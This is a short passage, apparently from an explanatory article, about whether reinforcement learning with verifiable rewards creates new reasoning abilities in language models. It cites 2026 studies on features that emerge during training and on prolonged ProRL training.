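Evidence that reinforcement learning creates entirely new skills is more tentative. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clear by the end. These features could have been present all along but too weak to measure.

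Longer training may matter most. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that the developers of ProRL argue that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that its base model fails even after extensive sampling. Zhu and colleagues found that the ProRL models had also changed more of their weights than any other RLVR models that they examined. It is unclear whether the new abilities required those extra changes, because longer training could produce both independently.
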